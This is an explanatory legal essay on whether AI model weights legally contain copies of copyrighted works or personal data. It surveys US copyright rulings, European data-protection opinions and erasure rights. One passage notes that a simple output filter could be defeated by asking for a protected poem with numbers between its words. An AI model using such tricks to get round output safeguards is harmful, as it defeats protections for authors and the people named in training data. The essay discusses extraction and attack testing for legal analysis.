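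Mondaq's *A Win for Visual Artists in the Copyright Battle* describes how the artists' new complaint relied on a boast by Stability AI's chief executive that the company had taken 100,000 gigabytes of images and "compressed it to a two-gigabyte file". At that rate, a 500-kilobyte picture would shrink to 10 bytes, enough to store about ten letters. But as in *GEMA v Suno*, the artists need to show only that the model kept some of their works.

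The Fashion Law's *Snapshot* identifies two theories of direct infringement in the new complaint. Under the "model theory", the trained model is itself an infringing copy or derivative work. Under the "distribution theory", giving someone the model amounts to giving them the artists' pictures.

On 12 August 2024, Judge Orrick let both theories proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability* (2024) quotes his explanation that both depend on whether the model contains the works "in some manner". At this stage, it did not matter that the model might contain them in a different medium from the originals, as "algorithmic or mathematical representations". Bloomberg Law's *Artists Advance ‘Compressed Copies’ Theory in Stability AI Suit* (2024) reported that the claims against the other defendants, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, also survived.

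The ruling establishes that storing a picture as numbers is no defence in itself, which section 101 already implies. Judge Orrick had to assume that the artists' factual allegations were true, so he did not decide whether Stable Diffusion contains any of the pictures. The court will not consider the evidence soon, because he has moved the summary judgment hearing to 29 September 2027 (PayAuthors, *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing*, 2026).

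Even if the model theory fails, the artists can still sue over the copies made for training. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024), a blog about AI litigation, pointed out that the defendants had not asked the judge to dismiss those claims. The availability of such claims helps explain why US courts have so rarely ruled on whether the model itself is a copy. Getty had to rely on the weights in London because it could not show that anyone had trained Stable Diffusion in the UK. In the United States, rightholders can usually sue over the training copies. Lemley and Cooper note that developers admit making these copies and defend them as fair use.

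Whether model weights count as a copy becomes important when the defendant did not train the model. If the weights contain a copy of a novel, anyone who downloads them makes another copy, and a website that hosts them may be distributing the novel. US copyright law does not require an infringer to know they are infringing. A hospital that installed a free model to write appointment letters could therefore be liable for copying a novel it did not know the model contained, although it might have a fair use defence.

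### Copying on the way to a model

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic over the books it had used to train Claude. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and bought millions of printed ones, which it scanned after cutting off the bindings, then discarded. It kept the files in a central library and took training data from it.

Judge William Alsup ruled on these copies separately in June 2025. He held that the training was fair use because it was highly *transformative*, meaning it served a new purpose. He also held that scanning purchased books was fair use, since each scan replaced a printed copy Anthropic already owned. He ruled that the pirated library was not fair use, because training a model on some of the books did not justify keeping a permanent collection of all of them. Anthropic later settled the claims over the pirated books.

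The authors argued that Anthropic's models had memorised their books almost word for word. Judge Alsup accepted this for the sake of argument, writing that each model retained "compressed" copies, "or so Authors contend and this order takes for granted". This did not change the result, because the authors had not alleged that Claude gave infringing text to its users, and Anthropic had put software between the model and the public to prevent that. He wrote that the authors would have "a different case" if users had received infringing text.

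This ruling comes closer to the Munich question than any other in the US, and it points the opposite way, since it allows a model to contain many copies and still be lawful. But the judge assumed, without finding, that the model contained copies, and the opinion treats the training and the memorised text as a single use. A future judge could ask separately whether fair use covers a novel that stays in a commercial model for years after training ends.

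Judge Alsup also compared training with reading, and observed that people have always memorised and drawn on books without paying each time. The comparison may come partly from the word "memorise", which Lemley and Cooper regret because it sounds like a metaphor for human memory. The difference between a memory and a model matters in law because section 101 defines copies as material objects. A file of weights can be duplicated quickly and in large numbers, unlike a person who knows a poem by heart.

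Judge Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after *Bartz*. Meta had also downloaded pirated books, but it won because the authors who sued had too little evidence. Even with prompts designed to make Llama repeat its training data, an expert could get no more than about 50 words from any of their books. The judge considered this too little to threaten the books' sales.

He thought another argument, known as *market dilution*, might have succeeded. A model can fill the market with competing novels and biographies, and buyers may choose these over the books in the training data even if the new books share no sentences with them. The authors had barely raised this theory and had presented no meaningful evidence for it. Under this theory, training can be unlawful even if the model has memorised nothing.

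The evidence of memorization in Llama also depended on who had sued. Researchers could extract less than 1% of *Sandman Slim*, by the lead plaintiff Richard Kadrey, from Llama 3.1 70B, but nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book. J.K. Rowling would have had much stronger evidence that a Llama model contained a copy of her book.

Training and output are even more clearly separate in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write *headnotes*, short summaries of the legal points in court opinions. ROSS, a start-up, wanted to build an AI search engine that answered legal questions with passages from those opinions.

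*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes how ROSS trained its software. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor based many of the questions on headnotes. A headnote stating that a landlord must repair a broken stair might have become "Must a landlord repair a broken stair?" The software learned from the graded passages which kinds of text answer which questions. It generated no text, and its users saw only extracts from opinions, which anyone may copy.

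The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, left most of *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc* to a jury in 2023. He later changed his mind and granted Thomson Reuters most of the summary judgment it wanted on direct infringement (Bibas, 2025). To decide whether ROSS had copied the headnotes, he compared them with the questions in the memos, not with anything in the finished software. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit quotes his remark that a memo question looked "more like a headnote" than like the underlying opinion.

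On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the decision for 2,243 headnotes, in the first US appeals court ruling on fair use in AI training. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains the reasoning. The court accepted that using headnotes in training was "arguably" slightly different from showing them to lawyers. But it found that Westlaw and ROSS both ultimately aimed to help people find relevant law, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS could have written its questions from ten million free court opinions but used the headnotes because that was quicker, and the court said that "ease is not a justification for copying".

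The two courts disagreed about how much output matters. On the third fair use factor, the amount copied, Judge Bibas had sided with ROSS because the public never saw the headnotes. The appeals court considered whether ROSS had taken more than it needed, and decided that it had. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* shows that the appeal asked directly about training for a search engine "that produced only non-infringing outputs", but such outputs were not enough for ROSS to win.

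| | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* | *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material copied | Pirated and purchased books | Pirated books | 2,243 headnotes, used in training memos |
| What users could get | No infringing text alleged | About 50 words at most from any of the authors' books | Extracts from court opinions |
| Memorisation | Near-complete, by assumption | Very little | Not at issue |
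| Ruling on training | Fair use | Fair use on the evidence presented | Not fair use |

The ROSS decision doesn't overrule the two California judgments, because the Third Circuit has no authority over courts there. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) also notes differences in the facts. Headnotes are less creative than most works in the generative AI cases, and ROSS competed more directly with the company it copied from. But *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* (Law360) reports that lawyers expect other courts to test the Third Circuit's reasoning soon.

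Judge Stein may be among the first to consider it, in the consolidated cases against OpenAI in New York. By October 2026, OpenAI's side had asked him for summary judgment. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightholders, filed a brief opposing the request. The group argues that AI training has no transformative purpose and that using material known to be pirated should weigh heavily against fair use.

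A federal judge in California is considering music publishers' claims that Anthropic infringed their copyrights in song lyrics. *GEMA v OpenAI* also concerned song lyrics. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a hearing the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which categories of outputs were in dispute.

### How easily must the work come out?

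Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract in the model's outputs. The format of the weights would then matter less than what the model can do. Under this test, a Llama model would not be a copy of *Sandman Slim*, although Meta trained it on the book.

Cooper and Grimmelmann use a wider definition, under which a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it even if ordinary prompts don't produce the text. For example, by one measure Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *The Da Vinci Code*, but researchers could extract only a small part of it word for word. A court that looked for straightforward extraction might find no copy of the novel, or a copy of a few scattered passages.

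The Copyright Office's position is closer to Cooper and Grimmelmann's, because it asks whether the model has retained protected expression and does not require that extraction be easy. The Office also considers that people who later copy the weights may infringe even if they took no part in the training. Courts do not have to agree with the Office, as the Second Circuit showed in *Cablevision*.

The functional test is the most likely to appeal to judges, because they can see a model reproduce a song but cannot read its weights. They would still have to decide how difficult extracting a work can be and still count as straightforward. According to Cooper and Grimmelmann, the New York Times alleged in its 2023 complaint that ChatGPT, given the beginning of an article, continued it for hundreds of words with only scattered changes. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands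 of attempts. If both accounts are accurate, a court would have to decide whether those attempts show that the model contained the article or that nobody could easily extract it.

Lemley and Cooper call the likely result "unsatisfying as a policy matter" and suggest changes to the law. One drawback of the functional test is that a model's legal status would depend on the skill of whoever tests it. For example, researchers extracted far more of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from a Llama model when they used longer prompts. If someone had discovered this a year after the model's release, the same file might have changed from a lawful product into an infringing copy, and everyone who had downloaded it might have become an infringer.

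The test could also encourage the wrong precautions. A developer can remove duplicate texts before training to reduce memorisation, or leave the training data alone and make memorised texts harder to extract. The second option may be cheaper, and might work just as well under a functional test. Haviv and colleagues would see less of a problem, because they want copyright law to concentrate on harm from outputs, and a text the model never outputs cannot replace a sale. Their view suits a chatbot better than a set of weights that anyone can download and modify.

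### A filter in front of the same weights

Suppose a chatbot recites the poem about the frozen river on request. The developer then adds an *output filter*, a separate program that blocks any reply matching a text on a list of protected texts. Users who ask for the poem now get a refusal. The weights file has not changed, and the developer's engineers can still get the poem by running the model without the filter.

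Section 101 defines a copy by what people can get from the object with the aid of a machine, so the poem is still in the weights even if the company doesn't let its customers see it. Similarly, an encrypted DVD of a film is a copy even though only an approved player will show it. Haviv and colleagues argue that an encrypted file is not a copy when nobody has the key, but here the developer has the key.

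*Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) supports this reading. Google scanned millions of library books and let the public search them, but showed only a few short snippets of each book and kept some pages permanently hidden. The Second Circuit still treated the stored scans as complete copies, and the limits on what the public could see helped Google show that the copying was fair. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup compared Anthropic's filtering to these limits.

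A functional test leads to the same result if the court applies it to the weights. If the court applied it to the chatbot instead, whether a copy existed would depend on whether the filter was working. A user might defeat a simple filter by asking for the poem with a number after each word. A thief who stole the weights would have a copy of the poem because the filter would be missing, while the developer, with an identical file and a working filter, would not. Cooper and Grimmelmann avoid this inconsistency by separating the model from the system around it. Whether the model has memorised the poem does not depend on the system's design, though the design affects whether users see the poem.

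Training the model to refuse requests for the poem changes the weights, but the model can learn to refuse without losing the text, and other prompts or a little further training may recover it. Under the functional test, a developer would have to show that the poem had become hard to extract from the new weights, not just that the model now refuses requests for it.

The filter belongs in the fair use analysis. According to the Copyright Office, effective limits on a model's outputs can make the amount copied in training weigh less against the developer. This may decide the case for a company that keeps its weights on its own servers, as Anthropic does with Claude. A developer that publishes its weights can't rely on a filter in the same way, since anyone who downloads them can run the model without it. Meta, which released its Llama weights, won *Kadrey* largely because the models could reproduce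 so little of the plaintiffs' books, although they could reproduce much more of *Harry Potter*.

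## Model weights as personal data

Privacy law raises a similar question, whether model weights contain personal data, and the answer affects more people than it does in copyright law. If weights do contain personal data, a bakery that downloads a free model to write its newsletter needs a legal basis under the GDPR to keep the file, and the people whose data is in it have rights against the bakery. If they don't, the GDPR covers the bakery's prompts and the model's outputs, but not the file. European regulators gave conflicting answers in 2024.

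### Hamburg's case that a model stores no personal data

The data protection authority of Hamburg, a German state, sided with the developers in July 2024. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) begins with how a model handles text. A typical tokeniser splits the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") into eight pieces, including "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "gel" and "ogen". In another context, "gel" might lead to "gelb", the German for yellow. The weights record how likely such pieces are to follow one another. In the authority's view, training turns texts about people into general patterns that no longer refer to any individual.

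The legal argument that model weights are not personal data depends on the words "relating to" in the GDPR's definition of personal data. The ECJ has held that IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers can be personal data, and people use all of these to refer to a particular person or to something that person owns. The token "ller" does not refer to anyone, and neither does its frequent pairing with "Mü". If the weights do not relate to anyone, they are not personal data, however well an extraction attack works.

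The Hamburg DPA also had a fallback argument based on *Breyer*, the 2016 ruling under which a means of identification doesn't count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort. Attackers need expertise, and they need the training data to tell a real record from an invented one. Researchers had put the cost of one attack at $200, but the DPA replied that this covered only the queries, not the experts' time or the nine terabytes of text they used for checking. Deliberately defeating a developer's safeguards might also be a crime in Germany.

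On this view, a company can keep a model on its server without duties under the GDPR. People can still demand access, correction or erasure, but only for the prompts and answers. If the developer broke the law during training, only the developer is responsible, and other companies may keep using the model. Denmark's data protection authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, comparing models with statistical reports.

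The practical case for the Hamburg position is strong. The bakery cannot look up Hannah Pryce in the weights, has no interest in her, and could do little with a request from her. The argument from tokens is weaker, because it would also apply to an ordinary text file. The essay relates to Pryce even though none of its individual letters do. Training preserved nearly all of a *Harry Potter* novel in a Llama model's weights, and it could preserve a widely copied biography in the same way.

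The fallback argument also has gaps. A researcher needs the training data to prove that a phone number came from it, but a stalker can call the number without that proof. *Breyer* concerned linking an anonymous internet address to a name, whereas an extracted sentence that begins "Hannah Pryce had a stroke" already contains the name.

### The European Data Protection Board's answer

The Irish data protection authority, which supervises many large technology companies, asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for an opinion in September 2024 because the national authorities had no common position. The Board adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* on 17 December 2024. The opinion is addressed to the national authorities, which should take "utmost account" of it, and does not bind the courts.

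The EDPB rejected Hamburg's premise. It considers that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that encoded information can relate to a person even when the link is not apparent. Some models, such as one trained on a person's voice recordings to imitate them, can never be anonymous because they are designed to provide personal data about the people in the training set.

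Other models need a case-by-case assessment. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant:

- that someone with direct access to the model could extract personal data about the people in its training data, including by methods that work only some of the time
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

The assessment covers all the means of identifying someone that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including people who were never supposed to have the model. Relevant factors include cost, time, the available technology and any other information that would help.

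The likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average is not enough. Suppose a developer trains a model on data about ten million people, and someone could realistically extract data about only ten of them, whose home addresses appear on thousands of web pages. The model fails the test because of those ten people.

An output filter alone cannot make the weights anonymous, because the test includes direct access. The filter can only lower the likelihood of obtaining personal data through queries.

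### What a developer has to prove

The developer must show that its model is anonymous. Authorities should examine how the developer chose its sources, whether it removed or pseudonymised personal data before training, and whether it used techniques such as *differential privacy*, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any one record can influence the model. They should also look for test results and an analysis comparing the number of parameters with the amount of training data, since a large model trained on little data can memorise more of it.

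The EDPB lists several attacks that a developer might test a model against, including *membership inference*, which tries to determine whether a particular person's data was in the training set. This can be harmful even if the model never reproduces a record. If a hospital trained a model only on stroke patients, learning that someone's file was in the training set reveals that they had a stroke. A model that resists one attack may not resist others, and a model that anyone can download may need tougher tests than one that only a few employees can use.

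If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that a developer took effective measures, it may find that the developer breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. A developer that never tested its model could therefore be in breach even if nobody has extracted a name from it. This is a heavy burden for companies that trained their models on text from across the web, because they may not know whose data they collected.

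### When the developer trained the model unlawfully

Whether the weights are anonymous also affects what happens after unlawful training. Suppose a developer trains a medical chatbot on stolen hospital letters, including Pryce's. The EDPB considers three scenarios.

In the first scenario, the weights still contain personal data and the developer runs the chatbot itself. If an authority orders the developer to delete the unlawfully processed data, the developer cannot keep using that data in the chatbot. Without such an order, the effect of the earlier breach depends on the circumstances. If the developer relies on legitimate interests to run the chatbot, the theft counts against the developer, partly because patients would not expect this use of their letters.

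In the second case, a clinic obtains the same model and runs it. The clinic must make an appropriate check that the developer did not train the model unlawfully, for instance by asking where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach. How thorough the check must be depends on the risk to the people in the training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law, but the clinic cannot treat that declaration as conclusive.

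In the third case, the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR then does not apply to the model's operation, so the theft does not make that operation unlawful. The GDPR still applies to the new personal data that patients type into the chatbot. Authorities can also punish the developer for the original training, and national law may be stricter. The EDPB cites an Italian rule that forbids using data processed in breach of data protection law.

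Hamburg would let the clinic use the model in all three scenarios. Under the EDPB's approach, the clinic can ignore the developer's conduct only if someone has shown that the model is anonymous, so buyers have a reason to ask for the results of anonymity tests.

### From the test to practice

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has published the most detailed instructions for developers. When it announced them on 22 July 2025, the CNIL cited the EDPB's view that the GDPR often applies to models trained on personal data, because they can memorise it (CNIL, 2025). The English version, *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (CNIL, 2026), lists warning signs of memorisation, including names or exact dates of birth in the training data, duplicated or unusual records, and a large number of parameters for the amount of data. A developer that finds such signs will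 usually have to attack its own model, starting with the easiest methods. The absence of warning signs does not prove that the model is safe.

In one of the CNIL's examples, a company trains a neural network to recognise household appliances from electricity use, but only a few homes in the training data have a certain appliance. The network may be noticeably more confident about those homes than about others with the same appliance, which would reveal that they were in the training data. Hamburg's argument about fragments of words does not address a model like this, because its data contains no text.

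In another example, a hospital takes a model trained on public text and trains it further on pseudonymised medical reports. Simple queries to the model then extract personal data that came from the public text. The hospital can stop testing and treat the medical reports as equally exposed, or try harder attacks to find out whether they are better protected. The GDPR applies to the model either way, but the necessary safeguards depend on whether the extractable data is public or confidential.

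The CNIL also separates the model from the system around it. A provider can place a model that fails the test inside a system that filters its answers and prevents users from reaching the weights. If the system withstands attack tests, its use may fall outside the GDPR even though the weights remain subject to it. A company could then use the system without taking on duties for the personal data in the weights, which would stay with the provider. Cooper and Grimmelmann similarly separate model from system for copyright.

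Better attacks may later show that a provider was wrong to call its model anonymous. The provider must then consider whether there has been a data breach, which it would have to report within 72 hours if people are at risk. The provider is not necessarily at fault if it tested the model properly and could not have foreseen the new method. Testing may soon become cheaper for developers, because the CNIL and other French bodies are building a shared software library for it through the PANAME project.

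The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) states that large language models trained on public sources generally contain extractable personal data, especially about public figures. The CNIL lets providers take difficulty and cost into account when they respond to requests, which addresses part of Hamburg's practical concern without denying that the data is there.

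The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a similar position in less detail. Developers had told it that their models do not "store" personal data. The ICO's *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024) listed this among several misconceptions and pointed out that the ICO had said in guidance since 2020 that models can contain personal data. The ICO was particularly concerned about models that anyone can download, but said more research was needed on when the risk arises.

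Trade bodies also argued that data in a model is not personal if the developer cannot tell whom it relates to. In *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, the ICO replied that developers must demonstrate that they cannot identify someone and must let that person provide information that might help identify them. If a model contains personal data, developers need a way to apply people's rights to the model as well as to the training data. Output filters may not be enough, because they leave the data in the model. According to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), the ICO was still preparing a statutory code of practice on AI in August 2026.

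Other German regulators have also moved away from Hamburg's view. A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* reports that the state's authority accepted in October 2024 that numbers used to encode data may identify a person. In July 2025, Germany's federal commissioner opened a consultation on AI models and said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word (BfDI, 2025).

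Two prominent decisions from 2025 dealt with parts of the AI pipeline other than the weights. A consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by Facebook and Instagram users. According to Hacker, the court found that the balance of interests favoured Meta, and that the GDPR's special rules for sensitive data did not prevent the training because the AI Act implicitly limits them. He calls the judgment "spectacularly misguided". Even if the court was right about training, a company may need a separate legal ground to keep the resulting weights. In Italy, the data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the chatbot Replika, €5 million over its legal basis for processing data, privacy notice and age checks, and opened a separate inquiry into how it had trained the model.

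### California's "abstract digital formats"

California addressed the question in Assembly Bill 1008, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 28 September 2024. It took effect on 1 January 2025, according to EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup*. The bill amended the California Consumer Privacy Act to provide that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats". *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, by Francis, Do and Gray, reports that these formats include "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". They also include compressed and encrypted files.

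An earlier version of the bill listed "the model weights of artificial neural networks", according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final wording instead refers to a whole system and what it can produce. It therefore covers a chatbot that finds a person's medical history in a search index, even if the chatbot's weights contain nothing about that person. It is less clear whether a system is still "capable" of outputting the history when a filter blocks it.

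The word "capable" in the California statute also sets no minimum likelihood. Read literally, it covers every language model, because a model can generate any ten-digit number, and some of those numbers are people's phone numbers. The EDPB avoids this problem by asking whether the likelihood of obtaining data about people in the training set is insignificant. A California court would probably need a similar limit.

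CCIA, a technology trade association, and other industry groups asked the governor to veto the bill, calling its AI wording "inaccurate and misleading" and objecting that it did not define "AI systems" (CCIA, 2024). The lack of a definition is a weakness, but the amendment is narrower than they implied. Information in a model must still meet the ordinary definition of personal information, which excludes publicly available information. An earlier draft would have stopped companies from treating data scraped from websites as publicly available. Without that change, Californians may have rights over a private customer record that a model has memorised, but not over a senator's official biography.

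| | Can weights contain personal data? | What decides it | What an output filter changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg DPA | No | Tokens and weights do not relate to a person | A recommended safeguard; the weights are outside the GDPR anyway |
| EDPB | Yes, depending on the model | Whether the likelihood of obtaining the data is insignificant | Can reduce the risk from queries, but not from direct access |
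| CNIL | Yes, and large language models trained on public sources generally do | The EDPB's test, usually with attack tests | Can take use of the system outside the GDPR, but not the model |
| ICO | Yes, some do | Whether the model contains data that allows people to be identified | May not be enough, because the data stays in the model |
| California | Yes, as part of an AI system | Whether the system is capable of outputting the information | Unclear |

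### Should the law regulate weights or outputs?

*Algorithms that remember* (2018), a paper by Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards that the EDPB cites, concluded that the law could classify some models as personal data. It drew on security research into membership inference and *model inversion*, in which an attacker uses a model to work out information about people in its training data. In one well-known experiment from 2015, researchers reconstructed a recognisable face from a facial recognition model, given only the person's name. The paper also explored which rights would follow from classifying models as personal data, and how useful those rights would be.

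Hacker applies this idea to language models by comparing their weights to encrypted information. In his comparison, prompts and inversion attacks are the keys. The weights are personal data if someone is reasonably likely to use a key, even by accident. He thinks many current language models meet this condition because simple prompts can extract personal data from them.

The Hamburg data protection authority rejected the comparison with encryption because the right key restores an encrypted text completely, whereas no key restores all of a model's training data. That is true, but the GDPR protects individuals, not training sets as a whole. If a fire destroys everything in an archive except one patient's medical file, the archive still holds that patient's personal data.

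Hacker also sees a parallel with copyright, since in both fields small parts of a model may contain protected content and are hard to remove without affecting the rest. But the legal thresholds differ. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find a copy only if a work is straightforward to extract, and a sentence that appears once in a thousand tries might not qualify. The likelihood of obtaining the same sentence may well be more than "insignificant" under the EDPB's test, because software can make a thousand queries quickly and cheaply.

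Hacker would also use different remedies for copyright and privacy. For copyright, he would let developers train on works and keep memorised ones in their models, provided they pay authors when the outputs draw on their works. Payment would not work as well for privacy, because people have no functioning market for licensing their personal data. He therefore wants legislators to decide which uses of personal data to permit and which to forbid.

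He proposes a specific exemption that would allow a model containing sensitive data to exist, limited to high-impact sectors and subject to safeguards. Without it, a developer might lawfully train a model on health data and then have no legal ground for keeping the model. The ECJ held in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the stricter rules for sensitive data apply to the whole set. If courts extended this reasoning to weights, one extractable diagnosis could bring an entire model under those rules.

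Under recital 33 of the European Commission's 2025 Digital Omnibus proposal, if a developer could remove memorised sensitive data only by re-engineering its model, it would instead have to keep the data out of the model's outputs. Hacker objects that this seems to displace people's rights to erasure and correction, and that such a change belongs in an article rather than a recital.

Others would not regulate the weights at all. *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), argues that privacy risk arises mainly when a model discloses personal information. If the weights contain some trace of Pryce's illness but no one ever obtains it, it is hard to say how she has been harmed. The brief adds that US federal law already works this way. The health privacy statute HIPAA, for example, regulates healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors,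 and generally does not apply to a developer that trains a model on web pages mentioning someone's illness.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice focused on outputs in a 2013 case about Google's autocomplete suggestions. It held that a search engine operator can be liable if it learns that a suggestion violates someone's rights and fails to keep that suggestion from reappearing. Hacker believes the same reasoning applies to language models. A rule about outputs is easier to enforce than one about weights because the person affected can show the court what appeared on the screen.

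ICLE also relies on evidence that memorisation is rare. It cites an experiment on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues confirmed 604 memorised passages among more than 600,000 outputs, or about 0.1%. But the researchers checked only the 1,800 outputs that looked most likely to be memorised, and about a third of those were. The 0.1% figure is therefore a minimum. It is also an average across all outputs, and a low average does not protect a person whose phone number is in one of the memorised passages.

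The main weakness of regulating only outputs is that once a company has published its weights, it cannot block a harmful answer on other people's computers, and Pryce may never find out who is running the model. In the EU, this approach would also require new legislation wherever weights contain personal data, because the GDPR treats storage as processing.

The Swiss law firm VISCHER takes a middle position in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024). It would decide whether weights are personal data from the perspective of the people who write the prompts and can see the outputs. The same weights could then be personal data for a company that uses them to research job applicants, but not for a bakery that has no such use for them. This resembles the ECJ's later approach to coded comments in *EDPS v SRB*. VISCHER's approach would spare many harmless users from duties they cannot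 fulfil. The EDPB's test is stricter because it also considers what outsiders might extract.

### A false date of birth

In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to *Generative AI and data protection*, OpenAI neither corrected the information nor answered a request about what data it was processing. noyb reported that OpenAI offered to block answers about the person but said it could not block the date of birth alone.

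Suppose that Hannah Pryce was born on 14 March 1961 and a chatbot says she was born on 2 June 1958. The answer is personal data even though it is false, and the Hamburg DPA would agree that she can ask the provider to correct it. Whether the weights contain the false date is a separate question, because the model may have learned it from an inaccurate web page or made it up.

Testing can help distinguish the two. A model that guessed evenly among the roughly 29,000 dates in 80 years would give any one of them about 0.003% of the time. If the chatbot answers 2 June 1958 nine times out of ten, however the user phrases the question, something in the weights makes that date more likely. It might still be a default answer that has nothing to do with Pryce, which the tester can check by asking about invented people with similar names. If the model gives them the same date, it is probably guessing.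 If it gives the date only for Pryce, the weights probably link that date to her name, although the link could come from a page about another Hannah Pryce.

If the weights do link the date to her, they contain inaccurate personal data under the EDPB's approach, which expressly includes inaccurate information that someone can extract from a model's parameters. ICLE's point that hallucination does not prove storage would not apply, because the model would be repeating something it had learned.

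ICLE's argument is much stronger if the date is a guess, and the EDPB's opinion is less clear about that case. One passage of the opinion requires evidence that no output relates to the people in the training data. An invented date relates to Pryce, so on a literal reading no chatbot that makes things up about people in its training data could be anonymous. The EDPB's summary of the test is narrower and covers only whether someone could obtain personal data about those people from the model. That is the better reading, because a guess reveals nothing that the model learned about her. If she was not in the training data, the test does not cover her, although the chatbot's answer would be just as wrong.

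How serious an error is depends on how people use the answer. Hacker would not treat a wrong date of birth in a casual chatbot reply as a breach of the GDPR's accuracy principle, but he would if an AI agent entered it in an application for an identity card. He considers some falsehoods serious in any context, such as a chatbot's false claim that a Norwegian man had murdered children. In the UK, the ICO notes that a developer's overriding legitimate interests can justify refusing to erase personal data, but not refusing to correct it if the person has evidence of the mistake.

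If the chatbot was guessing, there is no false record in the weights to correct. The provider can solve Pryce's problem by having the chatbot look up the right date or answer "I don't know". If the weights link the wrong date to her name, the same measures would correct the provider's chatbot, but anyone else with a copy of the weights could still get 2 June 1958 from it.

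## Deleting derived data: erasure, unlearning and court remedies

Suppose the user deletes the essay, and Hannah Pryce asks the chatbot's provider to erase everything it holds about her. The provider can remove the uploaded file in seconds, but the search index, summaries and backups remain, as do the model's weights if the developer trained on the essay. The provider's obligations for each depend on whether it still counts as Pryce's data and whether anyone knows how to remove her information from it.

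### What erasure requires

The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) sets out the six grounds on which Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure. For example, a person can demand erasure if an organisation no longer needs their data or processed it unlawfully. Five exceptions apply, including freedom of expression, legal duties to keep data and the defence of legal claims.

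Pryce has a good case. If the provider had no specific exception for processing health data, the processing was unlawful. Freedom of expression may let the user keep an essay about a friend in their own account, but it gives the provider much less reason to keep the essay in a training set.

| What remains | How the provider can erase it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | Delete the passages and their vectors by record number | Copies held by hosting vendors |
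| Summaries and saved memories | Search for Pryce and delete or edit the entries | Entries that describe her without naming her |
| Backups | Let them expire, and repeat the deletion if a backup is restored | Long or undefined retention periods |
| Weights | Retrain, unlearn or filter | Finding what the model has learned about her |

Half of the authorities that responded were concerned about backups. The EDPB accepts that editing a backup is not always advisable, since its purpose is to preserve data intact. An organisation that doesn't edit a backup should record erasure requests and apply them again after restoring it. Otherwise, restoring the backup after a server failure could bring the essay back a month after Pryce was told it had been deleted.

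Organisations may also anonymise data instead of deleting it, but some only mask names or replace them with codes, which the authorities do not accept as deletion. Deleting a sentence also fails to erase the data if the organisation keeps a vector from which someone can reconstruct the sentence.

Article 19 also requires whoever erases the data to tell everyone who received it, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A company that sent its vectors to a hosting vendor would therefore normally have to pass on Pryce's request.

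The right also applies to the weights if they contain personal data, although the CNIL lets a provider weigh the sensitivity of the data against the cost of compliance. In one example, a public figure asks a developer to erase their data from a large language model, and the developer may in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. In another, an insurance model reveals how much a customer received for a claim, and the provider must in principle offer a solution. A chatbot that told strangers about Pryce's stroke would be closer to the insurance example.

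In its July draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB (2026) acknowledges that personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes this admission but objects that the Board has not always adjusted its requirements to match. The difficulty could also count against developers, because if they cannot undo training, they have more reason to remove personal data beforehand, which is the first thing the CNIL asks them to do.

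US state laws give Pryce less. California's right to delete does not cover the essay, because it came from her friend. Virginia's law is wider and also covers data "obtained about" the consumer. Under California's regulations, a business can comply by erasing, deidentifying or aggregating the data, and it can leave backups alone until it restores or uses them. California now recognises that an AI system can contain personal information, so its right to delete could in principle apply to a model. A developer would probably reply that training had already aggregated the data, but that argument is weak if the model can reproduce a customer's record.

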